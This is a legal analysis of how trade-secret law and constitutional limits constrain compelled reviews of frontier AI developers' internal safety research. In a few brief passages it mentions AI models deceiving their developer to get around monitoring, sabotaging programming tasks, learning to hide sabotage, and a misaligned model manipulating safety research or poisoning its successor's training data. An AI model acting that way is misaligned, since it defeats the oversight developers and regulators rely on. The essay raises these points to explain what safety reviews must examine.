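# Trade Secrets, Regulator Confidentiality and Search Limits on Compelled AI Safety Review

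## What a compelled review would open, and what the law protects

Companies that train the most capable AI models also study the models' dangers, but publish only part of what they find. Governments have started to require that outsiders see more. The European Union regulates general-purpose AI models, California and New York have passed disclosure laws, Illinois has passed a law that will require yearly audits of developers, and members of Congress have introduced bills that go further than any state law. Existing law on business secrets constrains all of these measures, and the American ones also face constitutional limits on searches and on the taking of property.

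The companies concerned are frontier developers, firms that train models using more computing power than a legal threshold, such as 10^26 operations. The Illinois law also sets a revenue threshold of $500 million a year, and the law firm Akerman estimated in June 2026 that it would reach perhaps a dozen developers. Their internal safety research is their unpublished work on the risks of their models: test results, experiment code, agent transcripts, incident files and risk assessments. Compelled review means that an outsider examines this research because a law or an official order requires it. The outsider may be a public official or an outside reviewer, meaning any private auditor, evaluator or expert who examines a developer's work.

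### What a reviewer needs to see

How much access a reviewer needs depends on what the reviewer has to establish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an auditor should at minimum be able to send a model large numbers of queries and study the answers. That supports a modest conclusion, such as that three weeks of testing found no sign that the model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. To establish what the model would do if someone removed its safeguards, the auditor needs a version without them. Some questions also require the model's weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output) and permission to retrain the model on new data.

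Reviewers would also need documents and access to staff. Brundage and colleagues list records of computing use, incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes, decision logs and interviews with staff. Someone who wants to know whether a developer followed its own release rules has to compare the written policy with what the staff decided and the evidence they had at the time. Someone who wants to reproduce a developer's test result needs the test questions, the code that ran the experiment and the raw output, because the result can't be reproduced from the score alone.

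The same authors grade audits on four levels of assurance. An audit at the lowest level takes weeks, costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000, and relies heavily on the company's own statements. At the next level, the auditor spends months examining direct evidence and can catch cherry-picked results or a gap between policy and practice, for $1 million or more. The top two levels open nearly everything the company does to examination and cost several million dollars a year, but the authors concede that neither is feasible yet. All these costs are loose estimates. Brundage's organization, AVERI, also favours mandatory audits, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) noted, so the inventory is best read as what auditors would like to have. Still, it is hard to escape the trade-off that reviewers need more access to rely less on the company's word,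 and almost full access to stop relying on it.

Lawmakers pick a point on that scale when they decide what the auditor must assess. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the auditor checks whether a developer complied with the statute and with its own published safety framework. The U.S. House of Representatives' proposed *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also require an independent verification organization (IVO), a government-licensed outside reviewer, to judge whether the largest developers' safeguards are adequate. A reviewer can test compliance largely from records, but adequacy is harder to judge because it requires the experiments themselves.

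The definition of an incident also affects what a review would open. In both texts, a "critical safety incident" includes a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. A reviewer could not establish that from a summary and would have to read agent transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks with software tools) wrote and did. The texts differ on stolen weights. The House bill counts the theft itself as an incident, while the Illinois text counts it only if death or bodily injury follows. A review under the House bill may therefore open considerably more incident records than one under the Illinois text.

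These files grow as AI agents take over more of the research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes developers that use their own models to write training code, generate training data, run evaluations and conduct safety research. It cites Anthropic's disclosure that its staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from one such model, Mythos Preview. When an agent works for hours without human direction, the transcript may be the only account of why an experiment went as it did, because there is no human experimenter for a reviewer to question. The paper also warns that a misaligned or compromised model could manipulate safety research or poison its successor's training data. A reviewer therefore has reason to examine how the developer monitors its agents, but developers would rather keep those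 methods confidential.

### What counts as a trade secret

American law defines a trade secret in two main places. One is the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which gives owners a civil claim against people who steal or misuse their secrets. The act covers all forms of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic and engineering information, provided the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have independent economic value, actual or potential, because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

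The Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model statute that nearly every state has adopted in some form, has a shorter list of examples (including formulas, programs, methods and processes) and almost the same two conditions. New York, the main exception, relies on judge-made law.

Secrecy need not be absolute, so a developer can show its code to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement and still have a trade secret. It may lose the secret if it shows the code to people who owe no duty of silence. The information must also be valuable to someone who could use it, such as a competitor, and avoiding embarrassment does not count as value. Rivals remain free to discover the same thing on their own or to work it out from a product they obtained lawfully. The federal statute expressly does not prohibit otherwise lawful government activity, so a developer cannot turn a regulator away just by calling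 a file a trade secret. It needs some other law to do that, usually a constitutional one.

Suppose a developer has tested whether its new model will sabotage a programming task, and the safety file holds five items. This section sorts them using the statutory definition, but a judge would want evidence about the actual file.

| Item in the file | Likely status | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Protected | A rival that obtained them could run the model at once, and developers guard them closely. A developer that releases the weights to the public gives this up. |
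| The evaluation method | Arguable | A set of tasks that took months to devise may qualify. One that staff assembled from published tests probably does not. |
| A failed experiment | Arguable, leaning protected | Knowing that a method fails can save a rival time and computing power. |
| The incident log | Arguable, entry by entry | The bare fact of an incident has little value to a competitor. Details of the monitoring system may have some. |
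| A published result | Unprotected | Publication ended the secrecy, though not the secrecy of unpublished data behind the result. |

A failed experiment can qualify as a trade secret. The uniform act's commentary notes that lengthy and expensive research proving that a process will not work can be of great value to a competitor. Yet if the developer tried to train sabotage out of the model and only taught it to hide the sabotage better, that result is what a safety reviewer would most want to know, and arguably other developers should know it too. The definition of a trade secret contains no exception for information that the public needs.

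Much of a developer's reluctance to release the incident log, by contrast, would have nothing to do with competition. Charnock and colleagues distinguish competitive concerns from regulatory ones. They argue that developers can protect proprietary workflows by publishing high-level summaries and showing the details to trusted third parties, but admit that no such arrangement fully removes the risk that a regulator will dislike what it sees. Worrying about that risk may be rational, but it does not make the log a trade secret.

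Agencies also protect confidential business information, a wider category that includes commercial information whether or not it meets the trade-secret test. A schedule for the next training run might fall into this category.

### Why developers rely on secrecy

Patents and copyright are poorly suited to this kind of work. A patent applicant must explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it, and the patent office then publishes the explanation. In return, the owner gets exclusive rights that generally end 20 years after filing, but a training method can be outdated within a year. Software is also harder to patent because the Supreme Court held in *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* (2014) that running an abstract idea on a computer does not make it patentable. And a developer would struggle to prove infringement, since a rival uses its training methods on its own servers,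 where the developer can't see them.

Copyright protects expression, so it covers the text of a program but not the method the program carries out. It would not stop a competitor that learned the method from writing its own code. It is doubtful that copyright covers weights at all, because they are numbers that an automated process produced, and American copyright law requires a human author.

Trade secret protection has no registration fee, starts at once, and covers failed experiments as well as successful ones. It can last indefinitely, but it ends permanently if the information gets out, whether through a thief, a careless auditor or a statute. A patent owner loses nothing when a regulator publishes the patent, but a developer that depends on secrecy can lose the whole asset within hours. How the law compels disclosure therefore matters a great deal to that developer.

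### Four kinds of compulsion

A law can make a developer **publish**, which informs competitors too and cannot be reversed. The main limit is the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which lets the government take private property only for public use and only if it pays fair compensation. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can count as property for this purpose. The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. Akerman listed compelled speech, vagueness and the burden on interstate commerce as the three most likely constitutional challenges to the Illinois law, and thought the state well placed on all of them.

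A law can make a developer hand documents to a regulator. The Fourth Amendment bars the government from unreasonably searching or seizing people, homes, papers or possessions, and lets judges issue warrants only for probable cause. It also covers business records and premises, but its protection against a written demand for records is fairly modest, because the demand need only be relevant, reasonably specific and within the agency's authority. Once the regulator has the documents, the developer's trade secrets survive only as long as officials keep them confidential. The federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets without authorization, and Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information from people who request them.

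**Admitting an inspector** is more intrusive, because the official enters and chooses what to examine. The Fourth Amendment gives its strongest protection here. The government normally needs consent or a warrant, although an administrative warrant can rest on a neutral inspection plan instead of suspicion of a violation. In a few closely regulated industries, courts allow inspections without a warrant if set conditions are met. Whether AI development could become one of those industries is an open question.

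Illinois will require developers to **admit a private reviewer**. The Fourth Amendment restrains the government and those who act for it, and it is unsettled how far it would reach an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays but is required to have. Much of the protection comes instead from contract and trade-secret law, through confidentiality agreements and liability for leaks. The head of Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose partners include Google, Apple and Amazon, objected that the Illinois bill would expose sensitive systems to "untested auditors". Akerman also considers the shortage of settled auditing standards a substantial concern. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, although they have many secrets to protect.

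One mandate can combine several kinds of disclosure. In Illinois, an auditor will read unredacted material, at the developer's offices if the developer insists. The developer will then publish a redacted report and send the same version to the state. A developer might have no good objection to the auditor's visit but a strong one to publishing a particular paragraph on its website.

### The mandates as of December 2026

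Only the Illinois law, of the three state laws, requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to a timeline from Carahsoft, a technology vendor to governments. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records the House introduction and referral of H.R. 9925, one of the two federal bills. The trade publication MeriTalk described the other, the American AI Security Act, in November.

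| Measure | Who must open what | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large developers publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers publish a safety plan and report to the state | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers publish a framework and open necessary materials to a private auditor every year | Enacted; registration and incident reports from 1 January 2027, framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
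| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Large developers admit a yearly auditor; the very largest also admit a licensed IVO | Bill; introduced 23 July 2026, in committee |
| American AI Security Act | Developers give the National Security Agency (NSA) their models and information on training, safety tests and deployment plans before release | Bill; introduced 10 November 2026, in committee |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models keep documentation for regulators; the European Commission can demand documents and model access | Duties since August 2025; Commission enforcement powers since August 2026 |

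No American frontier-AI statute in force therefore requires a developer to give a private reviewer access. Akerman expected the courts to leave the Illinois law largely alone until mid-to-late 2027, so a ruling on its audit clause may not come before then.

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary arrangements. On 2 June 2026 the president signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to design a framework under which developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, based on their cyber capabilities. The access comes with terms on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure, and the order says those provisions may not be read to authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.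 A developer that consents on agreed terms has little basis for a claim under the Fourth Amendment or the Takings Clause. The order covers access to models and does not mention the research files behind them. The American AI Security Act would make a similar 30-day review mandatory and also require information on training and safety tests, although a developer could deploy if the government missed its deadline.

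In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord with President Trump. The accord gives regulators no right of access and, AP reported, relies largely on voluntary measures, including internal and external auditors who assess safety.

Congress may change this. The November elections gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The roundup also cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, the Democratic co-author of the FRONTIER Act, was reworking the bill and might go ahead without her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte. Her version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. It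 would also displace only less strict state laws, a change from the original bill, whose *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan) named the California, New York and Illinois statutes as targets of federal preemption.

Trump remains in office, however, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) described the scope and timing of any new law as uncertain under divided government. AP reported on 4 December that Congress had no consensus on which proposals would go into a final bill, or on whether federal rules should override state rules. Both House bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

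## When forced disclosure takes a trade secret

A law that makes a developer publish its research may take property without paying for it, whether Illinois or the next Congress passes it. In the leading case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984), a chemical company tried to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from publishing the company's pesticide safety data and using them to approve competitors' products. The Court upheld the pesticide law, as a summary in the Environmental Law Reporter (1984) recorded, but left the company with a possible claim for money. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, incorrectly wrote that the Court struck down part of the law.

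### What the Court decided in *Monsanto*

A company had to register a pesticide before selling it, and had to submit research to do so. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on its health, safety and environmental data and guarded them closely. In 1978 Congress amended the law to let EPA rely on one company's data when it considered another company's application. The original company kept exclusive use for ten years if the data concerned a new active ingredient. Otherwise a later applicant could use data less than 15 years old by offering to pay, and an arbitrator would set the price if the companies could not agree. EPA could also release health and safety data to qualified members of the public, even if the data contained trade secrets.

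A district court found these provisions unconstitutional and barred EPA from enforcing them. The Supreme Court set that judgment aside. It agreed that the data could be property, because Missouri law recognized trade secrets and an owner can sell them, place them in a trust or lose them in a bankruptcy. EPA argued that the federal statute displaced any state property right in the data. The Court replied that the Takings Clause would then mean nothing, since Congress could displace the state property right in anything it wanted to take. By the same reasoning, Congress could not avoid paying a frontier developer just by declaring that safety research is not property.

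Whether EPA would take that property depended mainly on what Monsanto could reasonably expect when it submitted the data, and the law had changed twice.

Until October 1972 the pesticide law did not mention disclosure of health and safety data. The federal Trade Secrets Act was already in force, but the Court did not regard its criminal penalties for officials as a promise of confidentiality to the companies. The Court reasoned that because pesticides had long attracted public concern and regulation, Monsanto should have foreseen that the government might one day prefer disclosure. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed, and the majority said little in reply. Officials had kept such data confidential as a matter of policy, and she could not see why a criminal prohibition gave a company less assurance than a clause in the pesticide law itself.

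From 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978, a company could mark its data as trade secrets when it submitted them. If EPA agreed that the data were trade secrets, the law barred the agency from publishing them or using them for another applicant without consent. The Court held that this explicit guarantee created a reasonable investment-backed expectation. Breaking the guarantee would destroy the advantage over competitors that gave the data their value, even though Monsanto could still use the data itself.

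After 30 September 1978, the statute specified what EPA could do with Monsanto's data. Monsanto kept submitting data under those terms, so it had little basis to object when EPA did what the statute allowed.

The Court held only that a taking might occur, even for the years of the guarantee. Monsanto would have to show that the data were trade secrets under Missouri law, that it had marked them as such, that EPA's action broke the guarantee and that arbitration had not made up the loss. No arbitration had happened yet. The arbitration scheme paid nothing for disclosure to the public, so Monsanto would have to seek compensation for that from the government.

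The company could sue the United States for compensation under the Tucker Act, a federal statute. The Fifth Amendment does not require the government to pay in advance, and a court will not block a lawful taking for public use if the owner can sue for the money afterwards. The district court was therefore wrong to issue an injunction. In effect, EPA could break its guarantee, but the government might have to compensate the company, which is weak protection if the secret is worth more than the company could prove in court.

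The court explained in a footnote that if published data reveal a product's harmful side effects and sales fall, the lost profit is not a taking of a trade secret, because the company has lost customers' confidence rather than an edge over its competitors. A frontier developer that lost customers after its incident log was published would therefore have no takings claim for those sales and could claim only for what its rivals learned from the log.

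### Safety files before, during and after a promise

Suppose a developer gives a federal agency its sabotage tests in 2027, without agreed terms. In 2028 Congress passes a law promising confidentiality for any file that a developer marks as a trade secret. In 2031 it amends the law to allow publication of anything relevant to catastrophic risk, and in 2032 the agency publishes all the tests.

Under the reasoning in *Monsanto*, the developer has no claim for the files from 2027, because the Trade Secrets Act is not a promise of confidentiality. The developer could reply that the Court relied on the history of pesticide regulation, and that AI has no comparable history. That argument is fair, but each new AI statute weakens it. Written terms would help the developer more. The voluntary testing arrangement under Executive Order 14409 includes confidentiality provisions, and an agency that signs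 such terms has arguably made the express promise that Monsanto lacked before 1972.

The developer has a good claim to compensation for files it submitted between 2028 and the amendment, provided that they are trade secrets and it marked them. Congress cannot remove that claim in 2031, because the Court looks at the developer's expectations on the day of submission. The developer has no claim for files it submits after the amendment if a court regards the submission as voluntary. Whether the submission is voluntary is a separate dispute, which depends on what the developer gets in return.

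Legislators may also create expectations unintentionally. Hattingh warned that early AI statutes let developers redact any trade secret, however important to safety, and so encourage them to expect the same treatment in future. A right to redact this year's report is a much weaker assurance than the one EPA gave, but a court might still count it as part of the legal background against which a developer invested.

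### Two tests for a taking

The Court took the test it applied to Monsanto's data from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The city had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower on top of it, and the Court found no taking. It considered how much the rule cost the owner, how far the rule upset reasonable investment-backed expectations, and the character of the government's action. Character roughly means whether the government has seized something or merely adjusted everyone's rights for the common good. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, calls its meaning "often mysterious". No formula fixes the weight of each factor, and one alone can decide a case, as expectations did for Monsanto's data.

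Courts skip this weighing when a rule removes all economically beneficial use of land. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), where a state law prevented a man from building on two beachfront lots, the Court held that such a rule is a taking in itself, or a *per se* taking, unless existing property law already denied the owner that use.

Publishing a trade secret looks like a total loss. The owner can still use the method but can no longer keep competitors from using it, and the Court in *Monsanto* said a trade secret's value lies in that power to exclude. But the *per se* rule for total losses in *Lucas* concerned land, and the Court cautioned there that regulation may make other kinds of property worthless without a taking. In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, Hattingh (2026) knew of nobody who had won a *per se* claim over a trade secret.

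The answer also depends on how a court defines the property. Publication destroys all of it if the property is a single evaluation method, but the loss may be slight if it is the developer's whole body of secret research. In *Penn Central* the Court considered the whole site and refused to treat the air above the station as a separate asset. That approach would favour the government here. In *Monsanto*, by contrast, the Court spoke of the value of the data themselves.

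### Cigarette ingredients in Massachusetts

The best-known case that companies won is the First Circuit's *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002). A 1996 Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to list the added ingredients of every brand in descending order of quantity. The state could publish a list if there was a reasonable scientific basis for thinking that publication "could reduce risks to public health" and the attorney general advised that it would not be a taking. The companies had spent millions of dollars on their recipes and had tried and failed to copy one another's. They argued that the lists would make copying much easier.

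They sued before submitting any lists. If they had complied first, they would have lost their secrets on terms they knew in advance, as Monsanto did after 1978. A frontier developer that thinks a publication law is unconstitutional has the same reason to sue before complying.

Two of the three judges found for the companies, but for different reasons. Judge Juan Torruella applied the *Penn Central* factors. He thought that the companies had some reasonable expectation of secrecy, because the law had long protected recipes of this kind, and that the economic harm could be tremendous. Neither point was necessarily enough, but the character of the state's action decided the case for him. Massachusetts would destroy the secrets entirely, and it had to show only that disclosure might bring a benefit. He also doubted that naming a dangerous additive in the middle of a long list would help smokers.

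Judge Bruce Selya thought most of this unnecessary. As he read *Monsanto*, government disclosure of a trade secret is a taking whenever the owner reasonably expected secrecy, regardless of the public-health purpose. He also saw no principled reason not to apply the *per se* rule to trade secrets. The total-loss theory was his second line of argument, though Musser presents it as his ground for decision. The third judge, Kermit Lipez, dissented. He read the law as promising confidentiality until the state met its own conditions for publishing, but Torruella replied that a mere possibility of health benefits was too easy to show.

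The disagreement between Torruella and Selya matters for AI. Under Torruella's approach, a state could defend a publication rule with evidence that publication makes people safer, and a rule confined to dangerous test results would be easier to defend than one that covered whole research files. Under Selya's, the state would have to compensate the secret's owner regardless of its reasons for the rule. Torruella objected that Selya's reading would cast doubt on many existing statutes, such as the one that requires EPA to disclose confidential chemical data when necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. The objection is strong because few legislatures could afford to buy every secret that bears on public safety.

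Unlike Monsanto, the companies also won an injunction. Torruella acknowledged that the usual remedy is compensation, but Massachusetts had waived that point by not raising it on appeal. A state that raised it might have been able to publish even after losing the argument about the taking. The decision binds federal courts only in Maine, Massachusetts, New Hampshire, Rhode Island and Puerto Rico, and none of the three states that have enacted frontier-AI laws is among them.

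### Disclosure in confidence

The same tobacco companies were already giving Texas brand-by-brand ingredient lists, and they never challenged the Texas law. Texas barred public disclosure of any list that was a trade secret.

A trade secret survives disclosure if the recipient must keep it confidential, so the companies kept theirs when they complied. Monsanto did not claim that EPA took its data by reading them to decide Monsanto's own application, and the Court found a potential taking only if EPA published the data or used them for a competitor's application. The Illinois audit is more like the Texas filing than the Massachusetts one, because only the auditor sees the unredacted material.

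But confidentiality does not defeat every claim. Between 1972 and 1978, EPA had promised exclusive use as well as confidentiality, so it might owe Monsanto compensation for relying on the data to approve a competitor's product, even if the competitor never saw the data. Justice O'Connor thought this less serious than publication because it left the company's position in foreign markets intact. In an AI audit, an outside reviewer might learn one developer's secret sabotage test. If the reviewer gave the test to a rival, the rival would not have to design its own. If the reviewer ran the test on the rival's model and reported only the score, the harm to the first developer would be much harder to identify. A mandate can avoid most of this trouble by letting reviewers use a developer's material only to review that developer.

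The developer's best argument is that the right to exclude others is central to a trade secret, and a compelled review forces it to let someone in. But the Court held that a secret's value lies in the advantage it gives over competitors, and an official who keeps the secret is not competing. A leak is a real risk, but the developer loses nothing until one happens. Even then, a takings claim would be a poor fit if the reviewer broke the rules, because courts generally look for an act that the government authorized, and the Tucker Act does not cover ordinary tort claims, such as negligence.

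So disclosure to a reviewer who has an enforceable duty to keep the secret is probably not a taking by itself, though the Supreme Court has never decided the point. The developer would have a stronger case if the duty gave little real protection, for instance if a private reviewer had signed no confidentiality agreement or could take a job with a rival the following month.

### A reviewer with a desk in the laboratory

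On-site review raises a different question because the law then requires access to the developer's premises as well as its information. *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) concerned a California rule that let union organizers enter farms to talk to workers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that the state had taken a right to enter the growers' land. This was a *per se* taking, so the growers did not have to show that the visits had cost them anything. The Court reached this result even though the visits were intermittent and the organizers were private individuals, not officials.

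On that reasoning, a law that gave reviewers a standing right to occupy an office at a frontier developer would be a taking unless one of the Court's exceptions applied. A single unauthorized entry is at most a trespass. Entries that property law has always allowed, including reasonable searches by officials, are not takings, so the developer has to rely on the Fourth Amendment for those. The government may also require access for reasonable health and safety inspections as a condition of a permit, license or registration. The majority expected most inspection programmes to be allowed on this ground, including those for pesticide makers, drug factories and nuclear materials.

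That health and safety exception fits AI imperfectly. A pesticide company that admits an inspector gets a valuable benefit in return, which is permission to sell. No American law requires a frontier developer to hold a license before it trains or releases a model. Illinois will make developers register from January 2027, but registration is not much of a benefit if it only tells the state who they are. The Court criticized the California rule, though, because union access was unrelated to any risk that the farms posed to the public, and a safety reviewer's access does relate to such a risk. A court that focused on the exception's purpose would probably apply it, while one that insisted on an actual permit might not.

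The Illinois law largely avoids the issue because the developer chooses its auditor, and on-site reading is an optional protection for the developer. The growers in *Cedar Point* could not choose which organizers came.

Even if the government lost such a case, it might not have to pay much. Compensation for the access would presumably be something like rent for the space plus the cost of the disruption. It would not include the value of the secrets in the building unless the reviewer's presence destroyed that value. *Cedar Point* applies even less readily to remote access, since a reviewer who logs in to a developer's servers does not set foot on its land.

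### Secrets as the price of a license

Monsanto argued that the 1978 amendments imposed an unconstitutional condition by forcing it to give up property in return for permission to sell. Under that doctrine, the government generally may not make people surrender a constitutional right to obtain a benefit that has little to do with the right. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument, reasoning that a company that knows the terms and submits its data to get a registration has made a voluntary trade, so long as the terms are rationally related to a legitimate government interest. Monsanto could instead keep its data secret and sell its pesticides only abroad.

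Almost any law could pass that test if every permission counted as a benefit, and later cases have narrowed it. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), the state would let a couple rebuild their beach house only if they let the public walk across their land. The Court held that building on your own land is a right that the state may regulate, not a benefit like a pesticide registration. Torruella relied on this in the tobacco case, reasoning that Massachusetts offered the companies only the chance to sell a legal product, whereas the pesticide scheme had given Monsanto a license and a period of exclusive use.

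*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) went further, holding that the *per se* rule against physically seizing property covers raisins as well as land. The case concerned a federal programme that required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop in some years to keep prices up. The government cited *Monsanto* and argued that growers who disliked the programme could leave the raisin market. The Court answered that selling produce across state lines is not a special favour that the government may withhold until the seller gives up its rights. It distinguished *Monsanto* because pesticides are dangerous, while raisins are "a healthy snack", and because the earlier case was about disclosing information on the danger.

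A frontier developer would therefore say that, like the raisin growers, it sells a lawful product and nobody has granted it anything, and that a state cannot turn ordinary business into a privilege by calling a disclosure law a condition of market access. California could defend its training-data law against xAI's challenge by arguing that disclosure is such a condition. Hattingh thinks this argument is considerably weaker for models already on the market since 2022, because a company cannot withdraw from sales it has already made.

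The government would argue that the product is closer to a pesticide, because the government wants information about hazards from the company that creates them. The Court described *Monsanto* that way in *Horne*. This looks like the better reading for safety research, but the tobacco case is an awkward precedent, since cigarettes are plainly dangerous and the companies still won. But the First Circuit decided that case 13 years before *Horne*, and a court today might give the hazard more weight.

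It is also unclear how closely the condition must fit the danger. *Monsanto* required only a rational relation. But since *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), the Court has required conditions on building permits to be connected to the harm the project would cause and roughly proportional to it. Torruella declined to use that stricter standard for trade secrets. In *Cedar Point*, the Court then applied it to health and safety inspections, but predicted that they would pass easily. A rule requiring a developer to show its sabotage tests to a regulator before release should meet even the stricter standard. A demand to publish the whole research archive, including abandoned training methods, would be harder to justify.

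### Designing a mandate that survives

Musser offers legislators four suggestions, which he describes as risk management and not as a prediction of what courts will do.

His most cautious suggestion is to rely less on disclosure. A regulator can set a numerical performance standard, or leave injured people to sue, without asking how a model works. This avoids the takings problem and may suit harms that regulators can measure from outside, such as unequal error rates. It is less promising for the dangers that internal safety research addresses, because nobody has agreed on how much risk of a model deceiving its developer is acceptable, and an inspector would still need the transcripts to check compliance.

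If disclosure is necessary, Musser would make it a condition of a benefit, such as a license to operate a model, and would not promise secrecy. The developer would then be in Monsanto's position after 1978. He acknowledges that scholars are divided over whether this is enough or imposes an unconstitutional condition. But Torruella found the Massachusetts law so destructive partly because it lacked a promise of secrecy, since a company that gives its secret to someone with no duty to keep it has already lost it. A regulator that promises nothing may therefore weaken the developer's expectation of secrecy but strengthen its claim of total loss. It would be safer for the regulator to promise confidentiality in general and specify in advance which kinds of finding it may publish.

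Musser's third proposal, and perhaps the most important in his view, is a procedure for claiming compensation outside the courts. He points to pesticide arbitration, which the Supreme Court said in 1984 that companies must use before suing for compensation. The Court declined to rule on whether the arbitration was constitutional, because no arbitrator had yet made an award, so Musser somewhat overstates the ruling when he says the Court "blessed" the procedure. A federal court in New York declared the arbitration provision unconstitutional in August 1984, according to a Justice Department stay application. The Supreme Court did not uphold binding arbitration with limited review by judges until *Thomas v. Union Carbide* in 1985.

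Arbitration between pesticide companies was also fairly easy to run, because a known competitor had used and paid for specific data, and the arbitrator could start from what the research had cost. If a state publishes a training method, every rival benefits and none owes anything, so taxpayers pay the compensation. The arbitrator would have to price one of the hundreds of techniques that make up a model, perhaps a few months before it becomes obsolete. The award could be trivial or enormous, and an agency that feared an enormous one would publish very little.

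The injunction against the tobacco law survived because Massachusetts did not object to it, so Musser is wrong to suggest that the law failed only because it had no such procedure. The proposal would still help a state more than the federal government, which owners can already sue for compensation under the Tucker Act. That act does not cover claims against states, so a developer would normally seek compensation from a state under that state's law and in its courts. In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), the Supreme Court said that injunctions will remain unavailable as long as owners have a way to obtain compensation. A judge is therefore less likely to suspend a state's statute if the state provides a clear way to obtain it.

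Finally, Musser tells regulators to be ready to litigate, since the government need not always pay when it acts in an emergency, and states have traditionally had more freedom to limit property rights to protect public health. The emergency argument might cover an order to publish details of a model that is currently attacking hospitals, but it applies poorly to a report due every year. The health argument did not persuade either judge in the Massachusetts majority, though Torruella left open the possibility that it might succeed if a state could show that publication works.

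## Laws that make developers publish, and what they may black out

A federal judge in California has weighed some of these takings arguments in an AI case, *xAI v. Bonta*. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, asked Judge Jesus Bernal to stop the state from enforcing AB 2013, a law that requires developers to publish a description of their training data. He refused on 4 March 2026, partly because xAI had not identified its trade secrets precisely enough. AB 2013 does not cover safety research as such, but a developer could raise the same objections to a law that required it to publish its test results.

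### What AB 2013 requires

Since 1 January 2026, anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system has had to post a high-level summary of its training data. The statute lists 12 topics for the summary, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). A developer must give the sources or owners of its datasets, their rough size, the kinds of data they contain and how the data serve the system's purpose. Other topics include personal information, intellectual property, licensing, data cleaning, collection dates and synthetic data.

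The law applies to companies of any size and to systems released since 1 January 2022. It sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably sue under its general law against unfair competition. No clause lets developers redact trade secrets, so they can protect them only by keeping the summary general. The statute does not define how general a "high-level" summary may be.

### The trade-secret claim

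xAI sued on 29 December 2025, arguing that the law forced it to give up trade secrets without compensation. PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* described the precautions listed in the complaint, such as confidentiality terms for staff, restricted storage and access that expires. The company also pointed to lawsuits involving OpenAI and Perplexity in which courts had let only the lawyers see training data.

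To win a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended enforcement during the lawsuit, xAI had to show that it was likely to succeed. Bernal thought it had talked too much about AI companies in general, and Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quoted his complaint about the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals". Strong security measures do not prove that any particular information they protect is a trade secret.

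The ruling did not end xAI's claim. According to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), Bernal wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", which is less than a likelihood. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* likewise cautioned that he had not endorsed the law's constitutionality.

The company also argued that the law is unconstitutionally vague because developers cannot tell how much detail it requires. This is hard to reconcile with the takings claim, because if the required detail is unclear, it is hard to prove that the law requires them to disclose trade secrets.

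xAI's competitors have made its position harder. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had posted summaries in general terms. OpenAI's summary groups its data into broad sources, such as public material, partnerships and users. If California accepts these summaries, xAI would have to show why its own must reveal more. Popular AI found that xAI had itself posted a summary that names similarly broad groups.

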